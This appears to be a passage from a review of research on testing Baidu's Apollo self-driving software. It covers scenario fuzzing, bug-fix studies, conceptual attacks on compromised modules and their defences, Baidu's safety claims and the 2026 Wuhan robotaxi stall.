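There are more types than the five AV-Fuzzer found. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that AV-Fuzzer kept finding the same kind of crash, and they attributed this to its score. A score that rewards closeness to a collision leads the search to generate variants of a few near misses and discard other situations that could have become dangerous.

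The first stage of a method published in February 2026 tries to collect as many conflicts as possible in one scenario. The method defines a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. If Apollo and another car pass the same spot up to 15 seconds apart, the program speeds the other car up or slows it down by 1 m/s to shorten that gap.

The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. For N conflicts with time gaps Δt₁ to Δt_N, its score is

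(1/N) × Σ(3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min)

where Δt_min is the smallest gap. Two conflicts with gaps of one and two seconds, for example, score 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The second term gives extra weight to the closest call, as older methods do, but by then the search has a varied set of situations to work on.

Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL 2021.3, running each search three times for 1,600 steps. On a straight road with two other cars, their method found 9 to 12 types of collision per run. It averaged 11, against 5 for AV-Fuzzer and 9 for MOSAT, a fuzzer that combines simple actions into longer manoeuvres. The method found almost the same total number of collisions as AV-Fuzzer (310 and 302), so its advantage over AV-Fuzzer was nearly all in variety. Without its first stage, the average fell to 7 types. On a full map of San Francisco with three other cars, the method found 12 to 14 types.

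The team sorted the collisions into types by hand, based on how the vehicles moved, and did not trace them to faults in Apollo's code. In one type, Apollo sideswipes a car that is straddling the centre line. Several types could come from the same bug, or one type could have several causes, so the 12 types do not necessarily correspond to 12 bugs. The team recorded only collisions they considered Apollo's fault, and they report no response from Baidu.

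### Perfect data, unrepeatable runs and simulator errors

PlanFuzz and DoppelTest both give Apollo perfect information about the objects around it, so they can't find crashes like the one in which Apollo mistook two cars for one. Pham and colleagues instead used perception to guide their fuzzing of simulated scenarios.

A failure may also disappear when researchers run the scenario again, because Apollo's modules can produce different outputs from one run to the next. DoppelTest reset every copy of Apollo and controlled the starting times precisely, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

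*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later provided a better solution for planning faults. It extracts a test of the planning module from a full simulation and runs that module by itself. These smaller tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full scenarios, gave the same result every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. This makes it much easier for a developer to check whether a fix works, but it doesn't make an unrealistic scenario more realistic.

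Simulators also have bugs. The developers traced three of the 34 bugs in the DriveFuzz study to the CARLA simulator. The DoppelTest team pointed out that in the simulator AV-Fuzzer and similar methods need, when a program tells another car to go from 5 to 10 m/s, the car jumps to the new speed instead of accelerating.

This could matter for the 2026 conflict search, which also uses LGSVL and can cut another car's speed by up to 6 m/s from one second to the next. Real brakes can slow a car that much over a second, but if the simulated car slows instantly, Apollo has less time to react than any real driver would. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this, so it is unclear how many of their collisions would still happen with more realistic braking.

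### What practitioners think

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies to 21 practitioners at a large carmaker and asked whether they could use the methods. The studies concerned end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles most of the path from sensor data to driving, so the answers apply only indirectly to Apollo, which uses separate modules. But 16 of the 17 were about generating dangerous scenarios, and half of those used searches broadly like the ones described here.

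The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant and already used some similar techniques. They particularly liked tests at the limit of what a car can physically do, such as emergency braking that just prevents a collision, because differences between systems are clearest there. They were much less interested in automated cars blocking one another, which they considered less critical than collisions.

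They mainly doubted whether the scenarios were realistic. They also pointed out that even a simple scenario has many variables, and that some methods chain together so many tools that they would be hard to fit into a company's existing process. One method they discussed, *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), trains a network during the search to pick the alterations most likely to cause new kinds of violation. They found it promising but could not adopt it yet, because many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives that they couldn't freely alter.

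They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. The Apollo studies, for example, differ in software version, simulator, oracle and definition of a distinct failure, so their totals can't be ranked against each other. One of the two questions the practitioners rated most important was how to argue that testing is complete. Song and colleagues found only one study that addressed it, and the practitioners still did not know how much coverage to aim for.

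## Bugs in Apollo's code and how far the research applies to Baidu's robotaxis

Researchers also study the bugs that Apollo's developers have already fixed, because the public GitHub repository records every change. From these records, researchers can tell which parts of the software developers had to repair most often, but not how dangerous the bugs were. The records also cover only the open release, and Baidu's robotaxis may run quite different code.

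### What the developers had to fix

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) compared Apollo with Autoware up to mid-2019. The researchers searched for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault" in the titles and tags of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's developers have accepted. They found 336 for Apollo and 430 for Autoware. Two researchers examined each one separately and then settled their disagreements.

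The final set had 499 bugs, 243 of them in Apollo. The researchers sorted them by 13 root causes (the programmer's mistake), 20 symptoms (what went wrong when the software ran) and 18 components. Incorrect algorithms caused 27.9% of all the bugs and incorrect configurations 27.3%, but these shares differed a lot between the two systems.

| Type of bug | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: incorrect algorithm | 74 (30%) | 65 (25%) |
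| Cause: incorrect documentation | 36 (15%) | 13 (5%) |
| Cause: incorrect configuration | 34 (14%) | 102 (40%) |
| Symptom: faulty driving | 100 (41%) | 40 (16%) |
| Symptom: program crashes | 24 (10%) | 29 (11%) |
| Symptom: software fails to build | 15 (6%) | 66 (26%) |
| Component: planning | 93 (38%) | 42 (16%) |
| Component: perception | 30 (12%) | 53 (21%) |
| Component: localisation | 10 (4%) | 47 (18%) |

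"Faulty driving" combines eight of the study's symptoms, such as errors in speed control, lane keeping and turning. Garcia and colleagues point out that Apollo's developers may have put more effort into finding such bugs, so Apollo's larger share doesn't mean that it drives worse than Autoware.

Across both systems, 90 of the 140 driving bugs were in planning. Researchers testing self-driving software had previously concentrated on object detection, which accounted for only 17 of Apollo's 243 bugs. Garcia and colleagues therefore argued for more work on planning, where fuzzing later found many of Apollo's faults.

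One of the study's examples from Apollo concerns U-turns. A piece of planning code should run only if the car is moving slower than a limit set for U-turns, is not changing lanes, and has a positive "reference line weight", which sets how strongly its path should follow a guide line along the road. Without the speed check, the planner presumably applies a rule meant for a slow car to a fast one and calculates an unsuitable path. The study counts this as a driving bug but doesn't describe what any car did as a result.

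The link between code and driving is clearer in a fault that DoppelTest exposed, where the car ran a red light because the code no longer took the light into account.

### Data that goes to the wrong place

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined how developers repaired bugs in the same two systems up to November 2023. Their sample contains 1,331 fixes, 338 for Apollo and 993 for Autoware. They included only pull requests that changed a single file, to avoid mixing separate repairs. This excludes fixes that span several files, which probably include some of the hardest.

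They classified each fix by the edit itself, using 15 "syntactic" patterns such as a changed "if" condition, and by its purpose, using 27 "semantic" patterns such as better path planning. In Apollo, the most common edit changed how one piece of code calls another (26.9%). The most common purposes were to make modules work together properly (12.4%), to correct the flow of data (11.2%) and to improve path planning (9.2%).

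A data-flow correction fixes how a value gets from the code that produces it to the code that uses it. These corrections made up 13.6% of the semantic patterns in the two systems combined and occurred in many modules.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this sort of mistake. In one bug, Autoware was supposed to delete outdated perception data but deleted signals from another source instead. A test could run that line and still pass unless it checked which data remained. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend data-flow testing, which checks whether values reach the places that need them, although it may take more computing time. They also want more tests of modules working together, and of stopping and parking, which developers often had to fix but researchers had rarely studied.

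The most promising targets for automated repair are small changes that developers make often. The team counted 187 corrections to the values that functions return and 166 to misused programming interfaces. Configuration errors are also common, but there has been little research on repairing them automatically. The team didn't build a repair tool, so it is unclear how many of these bugs one could fix. Bugs in algorithms will probably be harder to fix, since the repairs in the 2020 study changed 104 lines on average.

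### The code around the neural networks

Much of Apollo's ordinary code selects, checks and combines the outputs of neural networks. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) found 28 machine-learning models in Apollo 5.0, which had about 621,000 lines of code. The models detect traffic lights, lanes and obstacles, and predict where other road users will go.

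Apollo's traffic-light recognition, for example, combines neural networks with ordinary code. Apollo first looks up in its stored map where a light should be. One network finds the light in the camera image, and another, chosen according to the light's shape, estimates the colour. Ordinary code discards impossible detections, such as boxes with a negative area, and treats the colour as unknown if no estimate exceeds 0.5. A tracker then compares the result with earlier ones. If the network fails to recognise the colour in one image, the tracker can use the colour from a moment before. It also applies rules, such as that a yellow light will not turn green next.

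An attack that fools the network in a single image may therefore have no effect on the car, while a bug in the surrounding code can corrupt the network's correct output. Both are reasons to test the full stack. An outdated map could also cause errors in several models at once. Developers choose between models in a configuration file (there were four for detecting obstacles with a camera), so a wrong entry could make the car use an older, weaker model.

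Apollo's automated tests ran only 21.5% of the lines in this code and 13.3% of its branches (the alternative paths a program can take at a decision), according to Peng and colleagues. Coverage was higher in perception, which the developers told the team they had made an extra effort to test. These figures leave out Baidu's road tests and simulations, so they understate how much testing Apollo received. But a developer who breaks a line that the automated tests don't run may not find out until much later.

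### How one compromised module can hide a car

Apollo's modules send each other messages with many fields, and most modules receive more than they need. Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues analysed the code of Apollo 5.0 in *AVGuardian* and found that modules never used 520 of the 749 fields they received (69%), and that 61 of the 203 fields they sent were plain copies of data from elsewhere (30%). Apollo allowed modules to change these copied values, although they only needed to pass them on.

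The team assumed that an attacker already had full control of one module, and asked what damage the attacker could do. They did not carry out the takeover. They considered it realistic for the drivers, the small programs that read data from devices such as the GPS receiver, because Apollo's developers had repeatedly fixed memory bugs in them.

In one attack, the compromised module belongs to the GPS driver. It passes on the car's position and orientation, which perception uses to convert an obstacle's coordinates from the car's viewpoint to the outside world:

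y = Ax + b

Here x is the obstacle's position as seen from the car, A is a rotation and b is a shift. The attacker adds as much as 15 (presumably metres) to two of b's coordinates. This shifts every obstacle's computed position by the same amount, so a car directly ahead appears to be farther away and in another lane.

The other attack uses the LiDAR driver. Each point cloud comes with a width and a height, and perception uses these to decide how many points to copy. If the attacker sets the height to zero, perception copies nothing and detects no obstacles, although the laser points are intact. In both attacks, about five seconds of false messages led to a collision in Sim-control. The tests show that the false data reached the driving decisions, but Sim-control doesn't simulate physics, so they reveal little about how a real crash would unfold.

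These attacks need no laser or specially shaped object at the roadside, but breaking into a car's software may be much harder than putting a box on the road.

As a defence, Hong and colleagues built a system that deletes unused message fields before delivery and attaches a digital signature to copied ones, so that the receiver can detect any change. With this system, the average time between position estimate and driving command rose from 110 to 118 milliseconds. It doesn't protect against a module that falsifies a value it legitimately produces or stops sending messages. The prototype runs on ROS, whereas Apollo 5.0 uses Cyber RT, so Baidu would have to adapt it.

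Apollo's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the team's assumptions. They said they had kept the messages broad to make it easier for outsiders to contribute.

### Why a bug count is not a crash rate

A repository records only the bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. A count of these bugs therefore leaves out any dangerous fault that nobody has noticed, but includes spelling mistakes in the instructions. Only 5 of the 499 bugs in the 2020 study had reports that explicitly described a safety or security problem, although Garcia and colleagues thought many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical. The records also don't show how often a bug affected a car or how far the cars had driven.

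How a project is run also affects these figures. Path-planning improvements made up 27.3% of the semantic patterns in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Autoware's larger planning module and the project's openness to outside contributors, whereas Apollo's maintainers mostly accepted changes from Baidu employees. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that the largest group of bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, concerned the connection to different car models (31%). These differences are not evidence that one system is safer than another.

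### Do the robotaxis run this code?

Baidu develops both Apollo Go and the open Apollo release, but how much code they share is not publicly known. Peng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some cities were starting to use Apollo for taxi services. Their source was a newspaper report on free trial rides in Changsha, which is weak evidence about the software in the cars.

Since then, the designs seem to have diverged. Open Apollo 9.0 is still modular, according to *Moving Forward* (2024). For Apollo Go, Baidu's engineers now talk about end-to-end models, which rely mostly on a single neural network. *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that about 100 robotaxis already drive with a new architecture. That may well be the end-to-end design, though Baidu could also be using it alongside older modules.

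If Baidu's robotaxis use an end-to-end network instead of Apollo's planning rules, they may not have the bugs found in those rules. For instance, two cardboard boxes blocked Apollo 5.0 because of a fixed safety margin, and an end-to-end network need not contain such a rule. It could still learn to be too cautious, and the cause would be harder to find. Findings about sensors are more likely to apply, because the new system also combines cameras and LiDAR. But the attacks would have to work on its particular sensors and networks, which outsiders can't test as they can the open release.

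Baidu tests its robotaxis with its own simulator, Apollo World, which it presented on 3 November 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) describes it as a closed loop, in which simulated cars and pedestrians react to the robotaxi and the simulator produces new camera and LiDAR data as the robotaxi moves. LGSVL already fed simulated sensor data to Apollo in this way. Unlike LGSVL, Apollo World is a "world model", an AI model that has learned from recordings how a traffic scene develops. Baidu trained it on more than a billion selected frames, and it can also simulate complete trips.

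Baidu hopes to reduce road testing, which averages more than 700,000 kilometres for each new version of its driving model. Liang Wang, the chief architect of Baidu's driving group, said virtual tests help catch problems before the company puts less predictable end-to-end models into many cars. Baidu also says it uses its simulator, Apollo World, to train the fleet, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). That could make the simulator less useful as a test, because a driving model may learn to exploit its errors. Independent road data would help show whether this happens.

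### "Ten times safer"

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that robotaxis are roughly 10 times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The figures that accompany the claim are the distances Apollo Go's cars have driven, about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 390 million in total by then. Baidu's earnings report says that the service is "maintaining an excellent safety record".

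Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of crashes, which the report doesn't give. To check the claim, researchers would need to know that number and how serious the crashes were, and compare them with those of human drivers on similar roads. They would also have to separate driverless trips from the rest, because on the other trips a person may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. By mid-2026, about 240 million of the 350 million kilometres driven had been fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

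Apollo Go may be safer than human drivers. With hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, Baidu should have enough data to show it, at least for the more common types of crash.

### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stalled in the middle of the road in Wuhan. At least 100 were reportedly affected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, says 80 to 100. Some cars blocked ring roads and elevated roads, and one passenger was stuck for almost two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help.

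The police reported no injuries. The commentary says, however, that several drivers ran into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

No final official finding on the cause has been made public. The police preliminarily attributed it to a system fault, and the city's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating the root cause and would publish the result. A customer-service agent told one passenger that it was a network fault, while 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes it as a failure of the cloud system. The commentary gives the fullest explanation, which is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a "minimal-risk" response that stopped each car where it was. This fits the reports, but it is not an official finding. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed what had gone wrong or what it had changed.

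Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April and restarted it in three districts in August. According to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle such situations with its own systems when communication or remote assistance fails.

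If the commentary's explanation is right, studies of a single vehicle could have revealed part of the problem. A tester who cut the connection during a simulated drive would have seen the car stop in its lane, and some of the existing oracles would have counted that as a failure. PlanFuzz looks for unnecessary stops, and Liang and colleagues counted any stop of more than 15 seconds on a clear road as a failure. But these studies varied the traffic and the objects around the car, and did not include Apollo Go's cloud service.

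Even that test would not have shown why the night was so disruptive. Stopping may be reasonable for one car with a fault, but about 100 cars stopping at once block main roads and leave more passengers calling for help than the staff can handle. DoppelTest runs several copies of Apollo together, but they don't depend on a shared cloud service that can fail. To find this problem in advance, testers would have had to simulate the whole fleet losing its connection, including the emergency calls and the staff sent out to move the cars.
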